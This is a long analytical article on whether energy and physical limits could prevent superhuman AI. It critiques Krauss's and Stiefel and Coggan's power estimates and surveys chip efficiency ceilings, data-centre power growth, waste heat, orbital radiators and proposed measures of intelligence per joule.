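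Checking results may take more energy than learning. Shulman and Bostrom note that testing each candidate is typically the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary algorithm. In Go, the whole environment is a board and a few rules, so a test takes almost no energy beyond running the program. Running a proof checker also takes little energy. But testing whether a new drug works eventually requires giving it to patients and waiting, and a faster computer does little to shorten the wait.

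## Would a superhuman AI need more power than the world produces?

Some people argue that a superhuman AI would draw too much power to run, however little energy went into creating it. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a short version of this argument in 2015, and Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan made a longer one in 2023. All three compare the brain with a computer that does the same work, then compare the power that computer would need with what the world can supply.

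### Forty doublings

Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimates that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. He puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10¹² times as efficient to match it. That is about 40 doublings, which would take 120 years at his assumed rate of one every three years. Krauss sees no other obstacle in principle, so his argument concerns only when thinking machines will arrive.

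Sandberg replied that the energy efficiency of computing had been doubling every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. At that rate, forty doublings take 63 years, so computers would match the brain in 2078 rather than 2135. At Epoch AI's more recent figure of 40% a year, forty doublings take 82 years. Present chip designs probably can't sustain any of these rates for that long. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an estimate that these designs can become only about 200 times more efficient, which is fewer than eight doublings.

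However, a computer doesn't have to run on 10 watts. It can use as much power as its owner can supply, which in a large data centre is now about a gigawatt. Cutting the power needed from 10 terawatts to one gigawatt takes only 13 doublings of energy efficiency, or about 21 years at Koomey's pace.

The 10-terawatt figure is also doubtful. Krauss doesn't explain it, so Sandberg worked backwards from it. The world's computers then used an average of about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation, so 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. This is more than most estimates of the brain's computing. The average also includes many old, inefficient machines. A good graphics chip of the time used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which would have cut the 10 terawatts to 16 gigawatts. At Grok 4's energy per operation, the same computing takes a little under one gigawatt. If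 Sandberg's reconstruction is right, then eleven years after Krauss wrote, the computer he described could run within the capacity of a single site, the New Carlisle data centre.

### From a piece of mouse cortex to a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan start their calculation with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons of cortex and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. It therefore ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain.

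They scale this up in proportion to the number of neurons. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulated circuit, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse's, so simulating a human brain would need 2.7 gigawatts at the same slow speed. Running in real time would take 30,000 times as much computation each second, so they also multiply the power by that factor.

Their equation for the power of an artificial superintelligence is

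E = B × f × G × s,

where B is the power of one brain (12 watts), f is how many times less efficient the computer is, G is the number of people the machine has to outdo and s is how far it has to outdo them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. With G at 1, they get 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. With G at eight billion, they get 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output.

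Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10⁸, but the paper reports 9 × 10⁸, and this error carries through to every later result.

| Step | As published (watts) | Recalculated (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cortex, 10 million neurons | 2.7 × 10⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁵ |
| Human brain, 30,000 times too slow | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁹ |
| Human brain in real time | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹³ |
| Three times one person | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
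| Three times all of humanity | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

The conclusion still holds, because even the recalculated power needed to outdo one person is 200 times the generating capacity of the United States and more than 70 times the world's average electricity use.

The recalculation also shows that the brain's own power has no effect on E. Stiefel and Coggan divide the simulation's power by the brain's to get f, and the equation then multiplies by the brain's power again, which cancels it out. Although they call f "relative computational efficiency", the equation only gives the power a Blue Brain simulation would need at full size and full speed.

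The factor for humanity is the weakest of the four. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, yet they multiply the figure for one person by eight billion. Much of what those people's brains do is duplicated, since everyone has to learn to walk and talk. Very little of it goes into science or planning, so the figure for one person is the one worth testing.

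### How far the number can fall

The Blue Brain computer used about fifteen times as much energy per operation as Frontier, a supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan also mention. They suggest that a machine might be able to reproduce what a brain does without its precise biological detail, and that this could reduce the power needed by a factor of a thousand, but they say it would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem. By their published figure for one person, however, a thousandfold reduction would bring the power below the generating capacity of the United States.

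| Assumptions, each added to those above | Power to outdo one person threefold |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts |
| Division corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts |
| Grok 4's energy per operation | 3 × 10¹² watts |
| A thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail | 3 × 10⁹ watts |

The power in the last row would run about three data centres the size of New Carlisle. Newer chips might help less than this suggests, because brain simulations spend much of their time moving data and AI chips save energy by using less precise numbers. But the argument is much more fragile than a gap of "one thousand" to "one trillion" times American power generation makes it sound.

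The wording also changed between preprint and publication. *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, the preprint by Stiefel and Coggan, describes a "hard limit" that "will prevent" superintelligence. The published paper uses the phrase "highly unlikely" instead, which is easier to defend.

### No shortcuts

Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence takes equal computation, even in a machine built nothing like a brain. This premise connects the power needed to simulate a brain to the power needed by a machine that doesn't simulate one. Without it, their equation gives the power needed for only one way to build a mind, and probably one that uses much more power than necessary.

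Stiefel and Coggan defend their estimate mainly by arguing that neurons are complicated. The units in an artificial neural network add up their inputs and apply a simple function, while a real neuron also computes in its branches, changes its chemistry and switches genes on and off. Blue Brain left out many of these processes, so they call their estimate a lower bound. They also think clever algorithms lack the robustness and flexibility that real intelligence requires.

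Neurons are complex, but their role in thought may be simple. A neuron also has to stay alive, repair itself and fight infection, and a full simulation would include the chemistry for this. Adding that chemistry would increase the computation needed without showing that thought depends on it. The estimate already assumes enough detail to require about 4 × 10²³ FLOP for each second of human brain activity. Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at less than 10%.

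Stiefel has also defended the premise in online exchanges with critics. He held that there can be no shortcut, and that a deep learning network with 10⁷ nodes will not outperform a brain with 10¹¹ complex neurons. One critic pointed out that a hard disk can store 1.5 terabytes reliably at far less cost than anything built like a brain. Stiefel granted that he couldn't memorise a terabyte of numbers, but asked how many terabytes his squash playing takes up. He thought such questions had no good answers yet, because no measure of computation applies equally well to brains and computers.

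The point about squash is fair, but it raises a problem for the equation. If the brain's computation can't be measured in a computer's units, the value of f is unknown.

### The level at which a task is done

Sandberg objects that the same task can be done at very different levels. Suppose someone takes ten seconds to work out 47 × 36 in their head. Simulating their brain for those ten seconds with Blue Brain's method would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a chip can multiply the two numbers in a single operation. At the Blue Brain computer's efficiency, simulating a human brain for 14 seconds would use as much energy as Grok 4's entire final training run.

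Brains are just as inefficient at doing a computer's work. In Sandberg's sorting example, the brain used about 70 million times as much energy as the computer. People aren't 70 million times worse than computers at chess, though, because they don't play it by doing a chip's arithmetic. Brains and computers are both very inefficient at imitating each other, and Stiefel and Coggan measured only the inefficiency of computers imitating brains.

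Machines can also use methods that brains can't. Sandberg gives the example of inverting a matrix (a grid of numbers) to find the best weights for a network. This requires information from the whole network at once, while a synapse can use only nearby information. He concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that such an efficient system can exist.

His objection doesn't prove that every ability can be compressed like multiplication. Perhaps common sense or playing squash does need nearly all of the brain's activity. Sandberg admits that we can't say until we understand intelligence, and adds that by then the question will be moot. Meanwhile, we can look at what machines have done and how much power they used.

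### What the proofs of 2026 used

The world's data centres used an average of about 47 gigawatts of power in 2024. Even if that has since doubled, it is one ten-thousandth of Stiefel and Coggan's published figure for the power an AI would need to outdo one person. All of AI's achievements so far have used only a share of the data centres' power.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had settled a question that had eluded mathematicians for roughly 90 years. The system proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution fails, in finite time. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the company's account that the agents needed about 88 hours and roughly 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's account gives no energy figure, but published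 estimates of the energy per token allow a rough calculation.

| Basis for the energy per token | Joules per token | Total energy | Average power over 88 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 120 billion parameters | 0.37 | 13,000 kWh | 150 kilowatts |
| Typical GPT-4o query | 2.16 | 78,000 kWh | 890 kilowatts |
| Noor, one request at a time | 26 | 940,000 kWh | 11 megawatts |

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the lowest figure. The middle one comes from *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), which puts a 500-token query at about 0.3 watt-hours. The highest comes from *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* and assumes an older chip serving only one user, which wastes a lot of energy.

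The true figure could be above this range because the system was an unreleased model, probably larger than any in the table. The totals also leave out its training, the text the agents re-read at each step and the 17 hours spent converting the proof into a form a computer could check. But even if the highest row were a hundred times too low, the agents would have drawn only about a gigawatt. The middle estimate works out to about 89 watts per agent, slightly less than a human body uses, based on the number of agents in the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

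In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, while working with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. Williams recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book on superintelligence, imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on this problem. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used, but it can't have been more than the data centres available to him could supply.

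The two proofs show that a machine can do mathematics at the highest human level with a tiny fraction of the power that the equation assigns to one ordinary brain. They do not show that a machine has surpassed humans at everything, or even that these results were beyond human reach. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof himself, and mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

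### Can a machine lay a footpath?

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this kind of evidence. They do not accept AI's successes in limited domains, such as finding a way through a maze or producing text, as proof of human-level intelligence. They would consider a machine equivalent to a human only when it replicates the highest human cognitive abilities, including those that require agency and adaptation. In 2023 they thought that even laying a footpath, which involves planning, tools and varied materials, took more computing than any AI system could do.

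The exclusion was reasonable for mazes but is harder to justify for the Navier–Stokes proof, which required agents to pursue a goal for days and change their approach when an idea failed. Research mathematics is surely among the highest human cognitive abilities. It also fits part of the paper's definition of a superintelligence, which includes the ability to solve problems that people can't.

But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers, and a proof about fluids is not evidence that a robot can lay a path in the rain. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding.

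AI's remaining failures would support the energy limit only if they resulted from a lack of computing, and if the missing abilities needed thousands of times the power of all the world's data centres. The best argument for this is Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so these may involve much more hidden computation than proving theorems does. But this argument doesn't support the figure of 10¹⁴ watts, which still comes only from the brain simulation.

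The claim that intelligence needs enormous computing also risks becoming impossible to test. Stiefel and Coggan say that clever algorithms are not "truly intelligent" because they aren't robust, flexible or adaptable. If every success on modest computing counts as a clever algorithm in a limited domain, no success could count against the claim.

### The case for copying the brain

In 2026, Coggan published *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* with the biologist Hillel Chiel and other colleagues. The paper repeats the equation's result and applies it to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues judge the progress imagined there "very likely physically impossible" on current chip architectures because of the energy it would need. They offer no new calculation, so their judgment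 has the same weaknesses as the earlier one. Their paper also came out before the two proofs.

Most of the paper makes a different and better argument, that AI could save a lot of energy by copying features of biology. A typical AI chip multiplies every input by every weight, so its energy use grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons. In the brain, most neurons are silent at any moment, and each connects to only a small fraction of the others. The brain's energy use grows roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. Brains also reduce activity in circuits that a task doesn't need, and can often learn from a few examples where a language model needs a vast amount of text.

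None of this depends on the claim that equal intelligence requires equal computation. If anything, it is in tension with that claim, since learning from fewer examples or skipping unneeded circuits can produce the same ability with less computing. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these mechanisms would bring little benefit on today's AI chips, which are designed for dense arithmetic, so the largest savings may require different hardware.

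## How much room do chips, power supply and waste heat leave?

Even if an AI needs far less computing than a brain simulation, it has to run on real chips and real electricity. AI researchers often measure progress by effective compute, which is the number of operations a system performs, adjusted for how much its methods get out of each one. It is the product of four factors:

effective compute = power × time × operations per joule × ability per operation.

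Ability per operation reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. It has no natural unit, but researchers can measure its growth by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old result.

| Factor | Growth per year for frontier training | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 2 times | grid connections, money, eventually heat |
| Time | almost none | better methods overtake long runs |
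| Operations per joule | about 1.4 times | transistors and wires |
| Ability per operation | about 3 times or more | unknown |

These rates multiply to more than eightfold growth a year. Genewein and colleagues get about tenfold by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. A ceiling on one factor slows the growth of the product but doesn't stop it while the others keep rising.

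Developers have little room to gain by making training runs longer. With a fixed amount of power and a fixed finish date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Because chips and methods together improve about 4.2-fold a year, the best run length is 1 ÷ ln 4.2 years, or a little over eight months. There is more room to extend the time a finished model spends on a problem. The agents that settled the Navier–Stokes question ran for about 88 hours, and a year-long run would be about 100 times as long.

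### Where a chip's energy goes

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Grok 4's training used about three times as much energy per operation, partly because the processors account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

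Even inside the chip, arithmetic uses a small part of the energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energies for the steps in a modern processor. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present chips.) The table converts the paper's per-bit figures to figures for a 16-bit number.

| Step | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
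| Moving the number across the chip | 10 |
| Fetching it from main memory | 80 |
| Sending it to another chip | 16 to 160 |

To send a bit, a chip charges a wire, which takes an energy of

½ × C × V²,

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire holds per volt. Smaller transistors need less charge, but a centimetre of wire on a chip has had about the same capacitance since 2007. At 0.7 volts, charging that centimetre takes about 0.5 picojoules, three times as much as the arithmetic. Engineers could make the wires thinner, but that raises their resistance and delays the signal. Spacing them further apart makes the chip larger, so data have further to travel.

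Chips save energy by fetching a number once and using it repeatedly. A chip must use a number from main memory more than 500 times before fetching it takes less energy per use than the arithmetic.

### A ceiling for present transistors

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Ho and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics chips working with 32-bit numbers. AI chips have also become more efficient by using shorter numbers, but this cannot continue for long because the newest formats have only 4 bits.

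To estimate how far the trend can go, Ho and colleagues added up the least energy that transistors and wires could plausibly use in a 4-bit operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch each time. A practical chip might have to switch 3,000, because it also needs circuits for control and reliability. Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. For the wires, they assumed that the voltage could fall as low as 0.1 volts and the capacitance could fall tenfold.

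Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. A multiplication's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so 16-bit operations would reach about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the true ceiling could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Even at 207 times, each operation would use more than a million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

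At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years, so the trend would end in about 2039. The trend seems to have continued since the estimate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in a separate analysis that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by about 43% a year. Three years of 40% growth would have achieved a 2.7-fold improvement, leaving room for a further 75-fold or so.

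### Chips of other kinds

The ceiling applies only to digital chips that discard the energy in each bit they switch. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible logic, analogue computing, signals carried by light and chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these might do better, but most of the evidence so far comes from small demonstrations and forecasts.

Reversible chips recover some of a circuit's energy after each operation instead of losing it all as heat. Ho and colleagues consider them very challenging to build with ordinary transistors because the whole circuit must be redesigned. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits used. This supports the principle, but the test circuit was much smaller than the hardware needed to train a large model.

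Thermodynamic chips use the random motion of electrons to generate samples that ordinary chips have to calculate. The start-up Extropic announced in 2025 that such hardware could match a graphics chip on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. This estimate came from an analysis of a proposed system, and the task was tiny compared with those current models perform.

Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, counting each signal at a synapse as one multiplication. Of the 170 AI accelerators in a survey he used, most fell below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. If a multiplication is a fair substitute for what a synapse does, conventional engineering has already closed much of the efficiency gap with the brain.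 His estimate assumes that neurons fire 0.7 times a second. At four times a second, it would be nearly six times higher.

Olin-Ammentorp sees more promise in copying the brain's memory. He estimates that synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes of data where the brain uses it, while the largest accelerator in the survey held 0.288 terabytes. A chip with brain-scale memory beside its arithmetic units could avoid most of the data fetching that now dominates accelerators' energy use.

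### Fewer operations for the same ability

Algorithms have improved faster than chips. The computing needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of three each year, and language models have shown a similar trend. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate for modern AI of about a factor of six each year, and they attribute most of this progress to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

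The price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Epoch AI found that prices fell at different rates for different tasks in the two years to March 2025. Prices are a poor measure of energy use, though, because competition also lowers them.

If each year the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient, the energy needed falls 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the energy needed to train a model as able as Grok 4 would fall in about seven years from the food energy 17,700 people consume in childhood to the amount one person does.

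This trend measures how quickly developers can repeat what someone has already done. A new model can learn from an older one's output without repeating its training, so reaching a new ability first may take much more energy than reproducing it. Ostrovsky points out that the savings have not reduced AI's total energy use, because companies have built much larger models and attracted more customers.

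### Has hardware already hit a wall?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, thinks chips have little room left to improve. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. He attributes the gains since then to features that can each be added only once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements in the connections between chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

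His main physical argument is about moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a larger memory is necessarily further from the arithmetic units and therefore slower. Adding more arithmetic units does not help if memory cannot supply them with data fast enough. He says that the burden of moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a plain wire, but the energy to charge a wire grows only in proportion to its length.

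Dettmers combines this with a claim about ability per operation, that each equal step of progress takes a constant multiple of the resources used for the last one. Better chips used to supply that multiple at roughly constant cost. Without better chips, the cost must grow exponentially, so he predicted that scaling would continue for one or two more years. He compares this with human brains, which he thinks can't get larger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support the growth. The comparison is weak because a data centre can get more power by connecting to a second power station.

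Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software. Fu argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also notes that current models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips.

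Perfect use of the chips would therefore make training at most five times faster, and it would cut energy use by a smaller factor, because idle arithmetic units don't draw full power. Chips often sit idle while waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but this is another gain that developers can make only once.

The trend in computing per watt is better evidence against an immediate limit on progress, though it doesn't directly test a claim about performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. New chips therefore improved more at running agents than at arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a fixed memory bottleneck has stopped useful progress.

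Dettmers also thinks that the transformer, the standard design for language models, is close to physically optimal. Yet he says small Chinese companies have nearly matched the leading laboratories with far fewer resources, which suggests that they get more ability from each operation. His warning about chips may still prove right in the 2030s, when present transistors would also be running out of room to improve, according to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

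### Twelve orders of magnitude of software?

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimated how much each factor could increase if people placed no limits on growth. It estimates room for about 12 orders of magnitude in software, 2 in chips with present technology or 6 near the Landauer limit, and 5 in chip production using energy collected on Earth. With the higher figure for chips, the total is 23 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's output would add another 9.

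The software figure starts from a guess that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought compares this with the 10²⁹ FLOP it projects for training GPT-6. If both systems got the same value from each operation, the model would need to become 10⁵ times more efficient to match a person. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not select for the best possible learning algorithm.

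Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead would lower the estimate by a little over two orders of magnitude. The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude have even less support, because no one has built a learner that far beyond the brain. We can reasonably conclude that no known law limits software to near its present level, but there is little evidence for the figure of 12.

The production figure assumes that solar power could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so this would be 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Approaching this physical bound would require covering much of the Earth in panels. AI's share of electricity has risen since Forethought estimated it at 0.1% to 0.3%. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would use nearly 1% of world electricity if it ran continuously.

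### Power to 2030

Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that data centres' electricity use has grown by 12% a year since 2017, more than four times as fast as total electricity use. According to the EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 (an average of 108 gigawatts), or about 3% of total electricity use, up from 1.5% in 2024.

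By extending recent trends, Ostrovsky projects that American AI data centres alone will need 100 gigawatts in 2030. That is nearly all the power the IEA forecasts for data centres worldwide. The difference between the two forecasts depends mostly on how long AI's rapid growth lasts.

The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That is more than twice New Carlisle's present capacity, but capacity that doubled every ten months would reach about 3,800 megawatts by then. Either growth is about to slow or companies have not yet announced some of the sites that will sustain it.

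Ostrovsky projects that a single frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, helped produce a 2025 forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest run of 2030. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, puts the largest run so far at a little over 100 megawatts. If the largest run's power draw doubled every year from 100 megawatts in August 2026, it would reach 1.6 gigawatts in August 2030. Reaching 10 gigawatts by then would take faster growth, unless companies have already carried out much larger runs without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate them.

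The largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, so a 10-gigawatt training run would probably need several sites. Epoch AI has described how a dozen data centres thousands of kilometres apart could share such a run over fibre-optic cable.

### Waiting for a connection

AI companies often cannot get grid connections as quickly as they can build data centres. These delays are weak evidence of an energy shortage. Even if data centres drew 100 gigawatts, that would be only 0.5% of the energy people use.

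Companies have avoided the wait, usually by burning natural gas on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way, though levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, rose sharply in the surrounding neighbourhoods. According to Epoch AI (2025), companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less.

Grids also have spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build them for the few hours of highest demand. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down in those hours, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. That reduction is equivalent to switching everything off for 22 hours a year. Partial shutdowns would be inconvenient during a training run, which needs steady power, but they require no new power stations.

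Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. A company that can afford the chips can therefore pay well above the normal price for power. Ostrovsky expects that power supply in the United States will probably grow to meet demand, as it did before electricity use levelled off.

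Delays can still affect who leads and when. If power would otherwise have doubled every year, a two-year wait leaves a company with a quarter of the power it had planned. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would make up for that in about 15 months.

### A tenth of a degree

The Earth must eventually radiate the heat from data centres into space. How much this heat matters depends on its power per square metre of the planet's surface. The world's present energy use of 2 × 10¹³ watts, spread over 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap roughly 3 watts per square metre, about 75 times as much.

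Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, on the usual central estimate. Each extra watt per square metre therefore causes about 0.8 °C of warming. The table applies this to several amounts of power, assuming all of it is new heat.

| Source of heat | Watts | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
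| AI capacity at the end of 2025 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 0.00005 °C |
| American AI in 2030, if trends continue | 10¹¹ | 0.0002 | 0.0002 °C |
| All present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.04 | 0.03 °C |
| Enough for a tenth of a degree | 6 × 10¹³ | 0.13 | 0.1 °C |
| Stiefel and Coggan's machine, three times one person | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 | 1.5 °C |
| Equal to present greenhouse gases | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3 | 2.4 °C |

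AI would have to use three times as much energy as the whole world does now for its heat alone to warm the planet by a tenth of a degree. That is about 2,000 times AI's capacity in 2025, a level it would reach in 11 years if it doubled every year. Money, materials and politics would almost certainly slow that growth first.

The amount of new heat also depends on the power source. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar panels and wind turbines mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, though dark panels on pale ground do absorb some extra sunlight. Nuclear and fossil power add new heat. Fossil power also emits carbon dioxide, which is a much bigger problem than the heat because it goes on trapping energy long after the fuel has burned.

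Data centres could do a vast amount of computing with the power that would cause a tenth of a degree of warming. If their chips reached the ceiling estimated by Ho and colleagues and still used only 40% of that power, they could repeat all the arithmetic in Grok 4's final training run in under a tenth of a second.

### Radiators in orbit

Data centres in space would keep their heat away from the Earth. They would have no air or water to carry it off, so they would have to radiate it. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates

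ε × σ × T⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. At 300 kelvin and an ε of 0.9, a flat panel radiates about 830 watts per square metre from its two sides together. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of panel, and somewhat more to get rid of the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

That is huge compared with anything in orbit today, but the solar panels would be larger. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would need nearly 3 square kilometres per gigawatt. Radiating 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, which would match present greenhouse warming if released on the ground, would take about 1.8 million square kilometres of radiator, roughly the area of Libya. The practical limit in orbit would be how much material people could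 launch or make there.

Doubling a radiator's absolute temperature multiplies the heat it gives off by 16, so hotter radiators could be much smaller, but ordinary chips fail if they get too hot. Halving the computer's absolute temperature halves the Landauer limit, but radiating each watt then takes 16 times the area, so a computer working at the limit would need eight times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

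## Can intelligence per joule be measured?

Engineers can measure a chip's operations per joule with a power meter and a count of its operations. Intelligence per joule is that figure multiplied by intelligence per operation, which has no natural unit, so intelligence per joule has none either. Researchers have proposed several measures. Each requires a score for a system's intelligence and a rule for which energy to count, and changing either one can reverse how systems rank.

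*Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) shows that measured efficiency depends on which energy is counted and how the score is defined. In tests of AI agents whose language model ran on a separate server, metering only the agent's own program captured about 5% of the energy used. Dividing the energy by goals achieved, rather than goals attempted, changed which model came first in 6 of 14 rankings, because some models used little energy per attempt but were often wrong. Granite 8B finished every task in a test of tool use but passed none of the test's checks, so its energy per success is undefined.

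### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive a physical minimum. The score is a weighted sum over a fixed list of tasks,

I = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ,

where each P is the system's performance on a task, from 0 to 1, and each w reflects the task's difficulty. Watts per intelligence is the average power during the test divided by I.

Perrier writes the energy used as

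E = F × N × kT ln 2,

where N is the smallest number of bits that the computation must erase and F is the overhead factor, the number of times by which real hardware exceeds the Landauer limit for those erasures. The remaining step is an assumption that the score can't exceed some constant α times N. For a test that lasts τ seconds, it follows that

watts per intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

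Calculating a number from this requires the tasks, their weights, the temperature, τ, F and α, and nobody knows α for any interesting ability. Suppose each point on some test takes at least 10¹⁵ erasures, F is 10⁹ and the test lasts 100 seconds. The minimum is then 29 watts per point. If a more efficient program needed only 10¹² erasures per point, the minimum would be 0.03 watts per point. The same uncertainty makes F hard to determine, because a meter gives only the product of F and N.

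The assumption is also doubtful. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning means considering several possible futures and then merging or overwriting them, which is irreversible. But Bennett's reversible machine could also run a planner, using more time and memory. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversibility extends.

Dividing energy by time causes another problem. If two machines get the same score with the same total energy, but one takes ten times as long, the slower machine uses a tenth of the watts per unit of intelligence. By this measure it is ten times better, though a user would hardly agree.

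### Structure that pays for itself

A system that has learned something useful can often do later tasks with less work. Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, compares the reusable structure it has learned to a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up. To count as a catalyst, the structure must reduce erasures across a class of tasks, return close to its original state after each use and keep helping on new examples. A table of stored answers doesn't qualify because it doesn't help on new examples.

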